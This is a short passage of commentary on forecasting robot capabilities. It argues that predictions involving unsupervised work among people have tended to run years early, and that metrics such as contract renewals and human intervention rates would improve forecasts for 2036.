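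Capability forecasts have done worst when they depended on a machine working unsupervised among people or with varied objects. Most were years too early, partly because the forecasters had seen the demonstrations and were often raising money for the next stage. The August 2032 date for a robot-built house has the same weakness because it also depends on unsupervised work, although the people behind it have no money at stake. Forecasters who concluded from the delays that nothing would happen were also wrong, as Waymo's growth has shown.

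State of AI now tracks whether customers renew their robot contracts, how often people have to intervene, and what maintenance and integration cost. Such figures for a few hundred working humanoids would improve forecasts for 2036 more than another year of shipment counts.
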